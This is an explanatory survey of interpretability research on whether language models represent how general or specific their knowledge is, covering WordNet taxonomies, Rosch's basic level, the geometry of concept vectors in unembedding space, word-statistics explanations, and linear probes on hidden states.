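# Whether language models represent how general or specific their knowledge is

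## What it would mean for a model to represent levels of generality

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In the process it learns many facts, most of which hold at several levels of generality. Cairo is in Egypt, in Northern Africa and in Africa. An owl is a bird, an animal and an organism. Researchers who study levels of generality ask whether the network represents the specific and general versions of a fact as distinct but connected. They draw on psychology, where the study of category levels goes back to at least the 1970s, and on lexicography, which supplies the category trees. Their methods come mostly from interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal numbers.

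Suppose someone asks a model which country Cairo is in, and the model answers Libya. The country is wrong, but Libya is also in Northern Africa, so the model may still get the region and the continent right. If the model, or the people running it, can tell that the error is limited to the country, it could answer "somewhere in Northern Africa". Otherwise it can only guess a country or decline to answer.

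### Taxonomies and the basic level

A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each category falls under a more general one. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a category's level of abstraction by how much it includes. Animal includes more things than bird, so it is at a higher level. Linguists call the more general term of such a pair the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so animal is a hypernym of owl. Parent and child are looser terms for any node in a hierarchy and a node directly under it, whatever the link between them.

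Studies of language models often take their taxonomies from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his group began at Princeton University in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into more than 100,000 sets and links each set of nouns to its hypernyms. A noun y is a hypernym of x if native speakers accept the sentence "an x is a kind of y". The chain from dog runs up through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal, and all the noun chains end at entity.

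WordNet is an awkward measure of generality, though. Its depth is uneven. A Shetland pony sits about ten steps below entity, and several of those steps are technical terms such as equid and odd-toed ungulate, whereas the branch for kinds of person is only three or four levels deep. It is not strictly a tree either, since a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses the WordNet graph as its working definition of hierarchy, but Nava and Wyart first had to turn the graph into a tree. They kept one parent for each word, choosing parents so as to put words as deep as possible. They also left out words with more than one sense among their candidates and closed the gaps. Their results use depth in this pruned tree.

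Rosch and colleagues argued that taxonomies of concrete objects have a basic level, usually somewhere in the middle, at which people make their main distinctions. Chair is at the basic level, while furniture is more general and kitchen chair is more specific. Their explanation uses cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. For example, the cue validity of feathers for the category bird is P(bird | feathers), which is close to 1. The sum of these values over all of a category's attributes should be highest at the basic level. Furniture scores low because its members have few attributes in common, and kitchen chair scores low because other chairs have nearly all the same attributes. The sum is not itself a probability. Rosch and colleagues explain in a footnote that with a true probability the most inclusive category would always score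 highest, because every bird is also an animal. Similarly, a vague answer such as "somewhere on Earth" is almost certain to be right but almost useless.

To test the idea, they asked 200 students to list attributes for object names from three levels of nine taxonomies. Twenty students listed attributes for each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them wrote it down. Furniture had 3 attributes, the names one level down (chair, table, lamp) averaged 9.0, and more specific names such as kitchen chair averaged 10.3. For clothing, the counts were 3, 10.0 and 12.0 at the same three levels. Most of the increase came between the top and middle levels.

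Living things were an exception. Bird already had 11 attributes, against an average of 14.7 for cardinal, eagle and sparrow, so for these students the basic level was bird. The team had expected it to be one level lower, based on anthropologists' work on plant and animal names. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch attributed the difference to how little her subjects knew about species. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) also lists expertise and familiarity among the factors that influence basic-level effects. The basic level therefore depends partly on who is categorising, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on both ornithology papers and picture books to have the same one as an undergraduate.

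In another of the 1976 experiments, students wrote names under colour pictures of objects, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names they gave were at the basic level. They did this even when the packet contained two kinds of the same object, which only a more specific name would have told apart. Ignorance of the other names doesn't explain this, because in a follow-up, other students made no errors with the general names, and none with the specific names for 16 of 18 pairs of non-living things. So the level at which someone answers is poor evidence of which levels they know. Models may have a similar tendency. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama and Molmo, two models that take images as input, tended towards basic-level names, so a model that answers "dog" to a picture of a collie may well have recognised the collie.

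### Kinds, parts and dates

The owl and Cairo look alike in a diagram, but each is connected to the level above it by a different relation, and studies of language models often mix these relations.

An owl is a kind of bird, so it inherits the properties of birds, such as a beak and wings. Berlin, however, is one particular city, an instance of the class rather than a kind of city. WordNet had coded both relations in the same way, and in *WordNet Nouns* (2006), Miller and Hristea tried to separate them. They went through 24,073 sets of synonyms by hand and agreed on 7,671 that name instances, including cities, rivers, mountain peaks and planets.

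Cairo is part of Egypt, but a part does not inherit the properties of the whole. Egypt has a president and a coastline, and Cairo has neither. Part-of relations are also not always transitive. A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but people hesitate to call the branch part of the forest. Part-of relations between regions on a map are transitive, which is why city, country and continent behave much like a taxonomy. However, Rosch and colleagues deliberately left out categories with a part-whole structure, such as parts of the body, so their findings about the basic level may not apply to places.

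Dates also form a hierarchy, but much of it is visible in the wording. The 14th of March 1879 falls within March 1879, within 1879 and within the nineteenth century. Anyone can get the year from the full date by deleting words, without knowing anything about the event, whereas the name Cairo doesn't show that the city is in Egypt. A model that reliably turns dates into years may therefore only be copying the year from the text.

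These relations all involve entailment. If a woman was born in Cairo, she was born in Egypt, and if she was born on 14 March 1879, she was born in 1879. Whether the entailment holds depends on the claim as well as the hierarchy, since the mayor of Cairo is not the mayor of Egypt.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) mixes several relations by applying one method to hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Cairo is part of Egypt, Lionel Messi is an instance of soccer player, and soccer player is a kind of athlete. The main prompt asks for the best "higher-level label" in every case, while a variant uses "is part of" for places and "is a" for everything else. A pattern found in all five hierarchies would be evidence about hierarchy in a broad sense, but one found only for places might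 be about geography.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model and one of the four that Sakata and colleagues analyse, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. In the prompt "Cairo is part of", the vector for Cairo at first encodes little more than which piece of text it stands for, and later layers can add facts about the city.

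At the end the model has to choose a next token. It has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it compares each of these with the last hidden state by taking an inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Write h for the hidden state and uₜ for the unembedding vector of token t. The probability of t is then

P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

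where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The larger the inner product, the likelier the token.

A direction is given by a vector v with as many entries as h, and the inner product v · h measures how far the hidden state extends along it. If v · h is high for owl, eagle and sparrow but low for trout and hammer, then v serves as a concept vector for bird. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store high-level properties as directions like this one. Researchers can also add v to a hidden state, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output moves towards birds.

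Some studies look for directions among the unembedding vectors and others among the hidden states, and this choice limits what they can find. Unembedding vectors do not change with context, and each belongs to a single token, so studies that use them must leave out most names. A hidden state depends on all the text before it and can represent a name of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth.

### Membership, level and confidence

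Saying that a model represents levels of generality can mean any of three things:

- The model encodes category membership. Its hidden state for owl contains the information that an owl is a bird and an animal, and its hidden state for Cairo contains Egypt and Africa.
- The model encodes the abstraction level itself. General and specific categories differ in some systematic way, so that whatever marks animal as broader than owl also marks Africa as broader than Cairo.
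- The model holds separate confidence at each level. It can be unsure of the country and sure of the continent, and the difference exists somewhere in its internal state or its outputs.

A model can represent which categories a thing belongs to without representing how general those categories are. A model's hidden states could have one slot each for bird, animal, Egypt and Africa, with a 1 for members and a 0 for everything else. Then owl is (1, 1, 0, 0), trout is (0, 1, 0, 0), Cairo is (0, 0, 1, 1) and Nairobi is (0, 0, 0, 1). These states are enough to answer every membership question correctly, but nothing about the slots for animal and Africa, the two broader categories, makes them resemble each other more than animal resembles bird. An observer could work out the hierarchy by going through many examples and noticing that everything with a 1 for bird also has a 1 for animal, but no single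 hidden state contains that ordering. To encode level, the model would need something more, such as a fifth slot with a high value for the words "animal" and "Africa" and a low value for "owl" and "Cairo".

Nava and Wyart's mathematics separates a word's level of generality from the branch it is on. They consider a small tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. One pattern over these words distinguishes the branches by giving positive values to the plants and negative values to the animals. Another gives the same value to all the words on a level and lets the value change between levels, so it marks how far down the tree a word is but not its branch. Rosch divided human categories in much the same way, with a vertical dimension along which collie, dog, mammal and animal vary and a horizontal one along which dog, cat, car and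 chair vary.

The claim that a model "encodes the level" can be modest or ambitious. The modest version is that, given a pair such as "dog" and "animal", the model represents which is broader. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests this by swapping the two words in a sentence and inverting the expected label, and the results depend a good deal on which label is correct. The ambitious version is that the model places every category on a single scale, which works for animals, places and dates. Evidence for such a scale has to rule out simpler explanations. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) notes that speakers often make specific names by combining words, as in "sports car", so a classifier that separates "vehicle" from "sports car" may be responding only to the number of words. Word frequency is a less dependable shortcut than one might expect,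 since the general word was more common in nine of the 15 pairs of general and basic-level words that Rosch and colleagues could compare.

A model that represents membership also need not have a separate confidence for each level. Sakata and colleagues identify a parent from a hidden state by taking its inner product with a concept vector for each candidate and choosing the candidate with the largest result. If Egypt scores 9 and Libya 1 in one model, and Egypt scores 5.1 and Libya 5.0 in another, the readout returns Egypt both times and hides the near tie. The method also uses a separate linear map for each depth, so its answers at different depths may be inconsistent. In one example, it puts Leping, a Chinese city, in India, but gives Eastern Asia and Asia for the two levels above, although India is not in Eastern Asia. In another, it correctly puts the dolphin among the cetaceans but gives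 fish instead of mammal for the next level. The data contain only facts that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the Leping mistake comes from the readout, even though it looks like the mistake of a model that knows the region but not the country.

A model with separate confidence for each level of generality could be unsure which country a city is in but fairly sure of the continent. For example, it might give Egypt a probability of 0.5, Libya 0.2, and Sudan, Kenya and Jordan 0.1 each. The first three countries are in Northern Africa, so the region should get 0.8. Kenya adds another 0.1 for the continent, which makes 0.9. Confidence should never fall as the claim gets more general, because a claim can't be more probable than one it entails. But a network might not add up these probabilities. It might instead have one general signal for how familiar the city is, and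 be as unsure about the continent as about the country. Such a model could encode membership and abstraction level perfectly and still lack separate confidence.

A model's confidence at different levels of generality is hard to infer from next-token probabilities. After the words "Cairo is in", both "Egypt" and "Africa" are true continuations, but their probabilities are part of the same total of 1. A model might give "Egypt" 0.7 and "Africa" 0.05 merely because people usually name the country. One has to ask the model about the continent specifically to measure its confidence that Cairo is in Africa.

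### What the methods can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about category membership or level of generality, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to express hidden states as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It can find broad and narrow categories that researchers weren't looking for. But if no animal feature fires on the word "owl", the model may still represent the fact that owls are animals, because the SAE may have merged that fact into a feature for owls.

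In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state and track the output. Sakata and colleagues, for example, take the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract a direction for France from the hidden state, add one for Germany, and check whether the prediction flips. A flip shows that the directions can affect the answer, which a probe cannot show. It doesn't establish whether the model relies on them in ordinary use, and it gives little evidence about confidence. Knowledge editing makes a lasting change to one fact. After an edit that moves Cairo to Peru, a researcher can ask for the city's continent and see whether the answer changes to South America. If it does not, the model may lack the link between the specific fact and the general one, or the edit may have been too crude to act through it.

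Confidence measurements use token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence score that the model states. They test most directly whether a model is surer of the continent than of the country. They cannot show where that difference comes from, because a model that has only learned that people hedge less about continents could produce the same numbers.

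## The geometry of categories in vector space and two explanations of it

Categories are easiest to look for in a language model's last step, where a simple formula links the unembedding vectors to word probabilities. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) used this formula to derive the shape a hierarchy of categories should have, then looked for that shape in Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Nava and Wyart later derived a very similar shape from how often words appear near each other in text.

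### How a category becomes a vector

Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of tokens. The set for mammal contains "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on, and one category falls under another if all its tokens also belong to the other. They then define a concept vector by its intended effects. Adding the animal vector to the final hidden state should make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of one animal against another. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of animal and mammal. The animal vector should also have no effect on properties that vary independently of animal, such as whether the text is in English or French.

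This definition has a strong consequence. Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log-odds of token a against token b by

v · (uₐ − u_b)

whatever the context. For the change to be zero for every pair of animals, all animal words must have the same inner product with v, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". All the other words must share a single value too, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value 0. The inner product with v then works as a membership test. Park and colleagues also give v a definite length, equal to the distance that the member words extend along it, so that they can add and subtract the vectors of different categories. They don't expect training to produce such vectors exactly. In a real model the values should scatter around the two ideal ones.

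Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors before taking inner products, because the raw vectors spread much further in some directions than in others. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. It doesn't change the model's predictions as long as the hidden states undergo a matching change. But when the team only subtracted the average, the right angles that their theory predicts did not appear. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which trains a sparse autoencoder on unembedding vectors, also reports features with no coherent meaning when it leaves whitening out.

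### Right angles and simplices

Bird and fish both fall under animal, so adding the animal vector must not change the odds of a bird word against a fish word. The animal vector should therefore be orthogonal (at a right angle) to the difference between the bird and fish vectors. By a similar argument, it should be orthogonal to the difference between the bird and animal vectors. This means the bird vector is the animal vector plus an orthogonal vector that distinguishes birds from other animals.

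Here is an example with only three numbers per vector:

- The concept vectors are (2, 0, 0) for animal, (2, 2, 0) for bird and (2, 0, 2) for fish.
- The word vectors are (2, 2, −2) for "owl", (2, −2, 2) for "trout" and (0, 0, 0) for "hammer".

The inner product with animal is 4 for both "owl" and "trout" and 0 for "hammer". The inner product with bird is 8 for "owl" and 0 for "trout" and "hammer". Adding the animal vector to a hidden state raises the log-odds of "owl" against "hammer" by 4 and does not change the odds of "owl" against "trout". The refinement for bird is (0, 2, 0), which is orthogonal to animal.

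By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the child's vector is the squared length of the parent's vector plus that of the refinement. In the example, it is 4 for animal and 8 for bird. Vectors should therefore get longer along any chain from a general category to a specific one, such as animal, bird and owl. But length is only a limited indicator of abstraction level, because the theory does not fix the lengths of the refinements. A long vector on one branch may represent a broader category than a short vector on another.

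Sibling categories should form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners: a line segment for two, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes that the categories are mutually exclusive and that the model can divide probability among them in any way. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish all lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish likelier without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish likelier and leaves those odds unchanged. Park and colleagues use the broader word polytope for any set of categories, including unnatural sets such as dog, sandwich and running.

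### The test on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. This gave them 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words had a high average value and varied little. They estimated the direction from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%.

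The held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories, on a scale where a perfect member scores 1 and a non-member scores 0. Random words scored close to 0, and so did the held-out words when the team shuffled the vectors among the words. Words in the same category therefore share a direction, including words that weren't used to find it.

They also calculated the effect of adding one of these directions to the hidden state. Moving from plant towards animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. Moving from scientist towards contestant raised the log-odds of contestant words against scientist words by 14.42, while the log-odds between two kinds of contestant, athletes and players, changed by −0.15.

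Individual results are less consistent than these averages suggest. The change for mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a particular pair such as "dog" and "lizard" could easily triple or fall to a third. The calculation also follows directly from the output formula, and for these figures the team estimated the directions from all the words in each category, including the ones they then measured. The result shows that the directions separate the words well, but not that the model moves its own hidden states along them when it writes about animals.

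The test of hierarchy measures the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. Across the noun categories, the cosine was close to 0, which means the two were nearly at right angles. The results for verbs and for Llama 3 were similar.

### Whether random vectors also pass

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that we can learn little about language models from these patterns, because nearly any set of categories would produce them. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects, and again found right angles and polytopes. They also found both in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about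 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors further apart. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that, in simulations with enough dimensions, concepts tend to get nearly orthogonal vectors whether or not they depend on each other.

This objection seems decisive for polytopes. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on a line. So the fact that mammal, bird and fish form a triangle is no evidence that the model represents them as sibling categories.

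Another of the critics' examples is less damaging because it fits Park and colleagues' definition, which requires a word outside a category to score 0 on that category's vector. The critics found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the vector for sadness, and they object that opposites should point in opposite directions.

The parent-child test is harder to pass by chance than the critics suggest. If the vectors for a child and a parent are unrelated and equally long, the child vector minus the parent vector has a cosine with the parent of −1/√2, or about −0.71, rather than the 0 that orthogonality requires. As expected, when Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines moved far away from 0.

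Nonsense can still pass if every word in the child is also in the parent. Golechha and colleagues show this with an invented hierarchy in which tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". Suppose the three token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. On Park and colleagues' scaling, the vector for blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and the one for lant is a. The inner product of the two is 1/3. So is the inner product of blegg with itself, and the difference is therefore exactly orthogonal to blegg. (The critics write blegg as a + b + c, which would give −2 instead of 0, but their point survives the correction.)

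Park and colleagues had noticed this problem. Their shuffled vectors also produced right angles when they used all the words, so they repeated the test with a separate random 70% of the words for each category. A child category's sample then contained words missing from its parent's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, about nine standard deviations from the value expected by chance. The critics do not discuss this control.

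The control is weaker, though, when the parent category is much larger than the child. If each concept vector is roughly the average of its words, as Park and colleagues assume in their analysis, then shuffled vectors should give a cosine of about −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of words in the parent divided by the number in the child. The cosine is −0.24 when the parent is twice as large but only −0.10 when it is ten times as large, so a small category under a very broad one nearly passes the test even with shuffled vectors.

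The best evidence for real structure comes from the held-out words and from sibling categories, such as mammal and bird. The vectors for those two were clearly similar in Gemma but nearly unrelated after shuffling, which neither high dimension nor shared words can explain. Gemma's word vectors do cluster by category, with small clusters inside larger ones. Much of the orthogonality may follow from this clustering. If birds and fish differ from the average animal in unrelated directions, those directions will be close to orthogonal to the average because there are so many dimensions.

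Park and colleagues' whitening step works only at the final layer. Sakata and colleagues use fitted linear maps for the middle layers. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for right angles at every layer of 44 language and vision models, with each category represented by the average of its members. Parent and child had a cosine of about 0.72, the difference between them was nearly orthogonal to the parent at every layer, and the differences for two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. If a parent's average includes its children's members, some of this follows from the averaging itself. The children's differences from the parent then cancel out, so for four equally large and equally distinct children, those differences would have a mean cosine of −1/3 regardless of what the model had learned.

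### Word statistics as the source

Nava and Wyart offer a reason why the vectors cluster like this: words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", for instance, once one allows for how common each word is. They measure this with

M = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other and P_i P_j is what it would be if words were scattered at random. M is 0 for pairs that meet as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. In English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart, the average of M fell roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in the pruned WordNet tree. A good fit was f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d), where d is the number of links between them.

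Word2vec, a method from 2013, links these numbers to geometry. It gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear around it. It has no stack of layers, and a word's vector is the same in every context. The inner product of two word2vec vectors closely approximates the value of M for the two words, so the main axes along which the vectors spread are the eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that the table multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. The words spread further along axes with larger eigenvalues.

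Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about an idealised tree in which every branch has the same shape and M depends only on distance. Swapping two sibling branches leaves the table unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to vary only with level or to contrast the branches below a single node. If f is positive and falls with distance, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is positive for every word. Among the contrasts, the leading eigenvalue for a split high in the tree is at least as large as for one lower down, so broad branches separate before finer ones.

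### The case of four leaves

Take four words in two branches, with bird and fish under animal and flower and tree under plant. Siblings are two links apart, up to the parent and down again, and words on different branches are four links apart. The table of similarities is:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | f(0) | f(2) | f(4) | f(4) |
| fish | f(2) | f(0) | f(4) | f(4) |
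| flower | f(4) | f(4) | f(0) | f(2) |
| tree | f(4) | f(4) | f(2) | f(0) |

The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates the animals from the plants. Multiplying the first row by it gives f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign, so this is the eigenvalue. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) separates bird from fish, and its eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2), because the two f(4) terms drop out. With Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, f(0) = 1.967, f(2) = 0.166 and f(4) = 0.014, which gives:

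- 2.162 for the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), from f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4)
- 2.105 for animals against plants, from f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)
- 1.801 for bird against fish, and again for flower against tree, from f(0) − f(2)

The broad split comes before the two fine ones whenever siblings are more similar than words on different branches, because the gap between the broad split and the fine ones is 2[f(2) − f(4)]. The curve does not have to be exponential.

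The gap is much larger if the tree also includes the words "animal", "plant" and "organism". Nava and Wyart's formulas then give an eigenvalue of 2.71 for the broad split, while each fine split stays at 1.80. The leading pattern, with an eigenvalue of 3.47, is positive for all seven words but about 1.7 times as high for the three general words as for the four leaves. Word statistics therefore produce some information about abstraction level in this small case. However, the pattern that contrasts the most general word, "organism", with the four leaves has an eigenvalue of 1.73, which makes it weaker than any of the three splits between branches.

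### The tests in word2vec and Gemma

Real text is noisier than in the theory, and WordNet's branches differ in shape. To see how much of the pattern remains, Nava and Wyart drew up to 5,000 trees from WordNet for each top word. Each tree has 15 words, with three levels of two-way splits below the top word. They compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of word2vec vectors, which they calculated from the Wikipedia counts, and those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

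Their score measures how much the space spanned by the top k predicted eigenvectors overlaps with the space spanned by the top k real ones. They compare spaces rather than individual eigenvectors because the theory gives equal eigenvalues to splits at the same level, such as bird against fish and flower against tree, and noise can then mix the two patterns freely. Both sets of vectors scored well above a baseline with shuffled labels and also beat a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree.

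Only 21 top words had enough descendants for trees of this size. With seven-word trees, 144 did, and most of them still scored above the stricter baseline. The coarse-to-fine pattern also held for Gemma vectors without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles disappeared when they left whitening out.

Nava and Wyart then ran Park and colleagues' parent-child test, with its separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone. These vectors also passed, with cosines close to 0 for true parents and well away from 0 for random ones, though the cosines varied more than Gemma's. The control that rules out meaningless vectors therefore does not rule out word statistics as the explanation. But the artificial vectors have the WordNet tree built in, because the curve takes distances in that tree as input. They show that similarity falling with distance is enough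 to produce the right angles. The evidence that similarity falls this way in real text is the Wikipedia measurement, which is an average over pairs that vary a good deal.

### A working structure or a by-product

Nava and Wyart describe Park and colleagues' account as functional, because it derives the geometry from what concept vectors should do. In Nava and Wyart's own account, the geometry emerges from pairwise word statistics. The two accounts may be compatible, because Park and colleagues say they are trying to explain what structure linear representations have if they exist, not why they exist. Vectors that arose from word statistics could satisfy their definition.

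The two accounts differ in their predictions. Park and colleagues' theorem makes the right angles exact, so any departure from them is due to noise or imperfect learning. In Nava and Wyart's model, the angles are slightly off even without noise. The theorem also leaves open how large each refinement is, whereas the statistical account ranks broad splits above fine ones, and the experiments found that order. The statistical account also implies that the same geometry should exist in word2vec, which only summarises word counts, and it does exist there. All of this favours word statistics as the origin of the pattern in unembedding vectors.

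A sharper test would use words that often appear in text alongside members of a different category. Whales are mammals, but writers mention them alongside fish, ships and the sea. If the geometry comes only from word statistics, the vector for "whale" should be shifted towards the vectors for fish. If the model needs the geometry to distinguish categories, training should have moved "whale" towards the vectors for mammals. Both studies mainly report patterns across many categories, which would hide such cases.

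The middle layers should also help decide between the two explanations, because a structure that serves the model's reasoning should be visible where the reasoning takes place. Nava and Wyart found a much weaker match there than in the unembedding vectors, though it was still above the baselines. However, they looked at only one layer in each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the input was a bare word such as "Animal". With such an input, the model has little need to work out that an owl is an animal.

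Vision models are hard to explain with an account based purely on words. Shang and colleagues report the same right angles in them, including in some models trained on images without captions. The averaging may produce part of that result. If the rest is real, the more general explanation would be that things in the same category resemble each other in whatever data a model learns from, and that in text this resemblance takes the form of word co-occurrence.

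Nava and Wyart's theory also covers only word2vec-style vectors, and they list extending it to the training of full language models as an open problem. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It derives concepts from the statistics of which tokens follow which contexts, and concludes that a network learns the most important distinctions first. It illustrates this with a small image classifier.

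Even if this geometry is a by-product of word statistics, it can still be useful to the model. If animal words share a direction, any layer that pushes the hidden state in that direction makes all of them more likely at once, with no extra mechanism. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace other shapes, such as the circle formed by the months and the curve formed by historical years, to word statistics. They cite earlier work in which a language model uses the curved arrangement of a sequence to count up and down.

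Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The first half is plausible, but their evidence does not establish the second. They show that word statistics are sufficient to produce the geometry, but its usefulness could still have contributed. Function and statistics are also hard to separate in a language model, because training it to predict words trains it to match the statistics of text.

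One way to find out would be to remove the relevant statistics from the training text, but this is difficult. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a circle in their word embeddings, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Deleting every sentence that mentions both owls and birds would probably fail too, because "nest", "feather" and "wing" would still connect them.

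## Reading category membership from hidden states

The evidence so far comes mostly from unembedding vectors. Researchers usually train a linear probe to find out whether a hidden state contains the fact that an owl is a bird.

### Training a probe

A researcher runs sentences about owls, trout and hammers through the model, saves the hidden state h of each noun and labels it with a category. The probe has a weight vector w and a constant b for each category. It gives category c the probability

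P(c) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the right categories get high probabilities. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on hidden states that were not in its training data.

A probe's high score may depend more on what the probe has learned than on what the model represents. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers and usually identifies its word, so a probe can memorise "bird" as the label for "owl" as it could any other label. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with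 an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe learned random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity, where a probe predicts real labels much better than random ones, as a sign that the hidden states encode a property. High selectivity is not enough to show this for category membership. An owl is a bird in every sentence, so the real labels are as fixed as the random ones, and a probe could memorize both. The probe therefore has to be tested on words that were not in its training data.

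A probe may also classify a new word correctly only because the word is similar to those in its training set. The hidden state for "heron" probably lies close to those for "owl" and "eagle" because writers use the three words in similar ways. A probe trained on "owl" and "eagle" will then label "heron" a bird, even if the model doesn't link "heron" to the more general concept. A stricter test holds out a whole subtree, so that neither the children nor their parents appear in training. An ordinary probe won't work for this test because it has no weights for a category it was never trained on, so the method has to use some representation of the parent as well as the child.

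### Early tests on BERT, and a recent one on Llama

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in blanks in text. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) gave it 576 prompts such as "A robin is a ___" and compared the probabilities it assigned to nine categories. The right category came first for 67.5% of the prompts. With plurals, as in "robins are ___", the figure fell to 44.1%, and BERT got both forms right in only 36.6% of cases. For example, it classed "car" as a vehicle but "cars" as trees. The plural prompt is arguably harder because an adjective often follows "cars are", but the comparison included only the nine category nouns.

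The team also trained a small neural network to judge from two hidden states whether one word was a hypernym of the other. It had to accept skyscraper and building, for example, but reject skyscraper and vehicle. When the hypernyms in the test had also appeared in training, accuracy was 92.8%, even though the more specific words were new. When the hypernyms were new too, accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Static word vectors, which ignore context, did about as well, at 58.2%. The network had apparently learned to recognize particular categories, such as birds and buildings, rather than what makes one word more general than another. But it had few chances to learn the relation, because the data contained only nine hypernyms and each round of training left some of them out.

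Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with Llama 3.1 8B and thousands of noun pairs. No word appeared in both training and test, and the two words of a pair always came from different sentences. The probe had to identify the relation between them, such as hypernym, part or synonym. After subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors, they got 0.25 for hypernyms on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.12 for static vectors. They also tested whether the probe reversed its answer when the two words were swapped, and the score after the same subtraction was 0.18. When trained only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, the probe did worse the more links separated the two words. These scores come from Llama's final layer and suggest that any general is-a pattern there is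 weak. They may understate what Llama represents, because the hidden state in that layer mainly serves to predict the next word.

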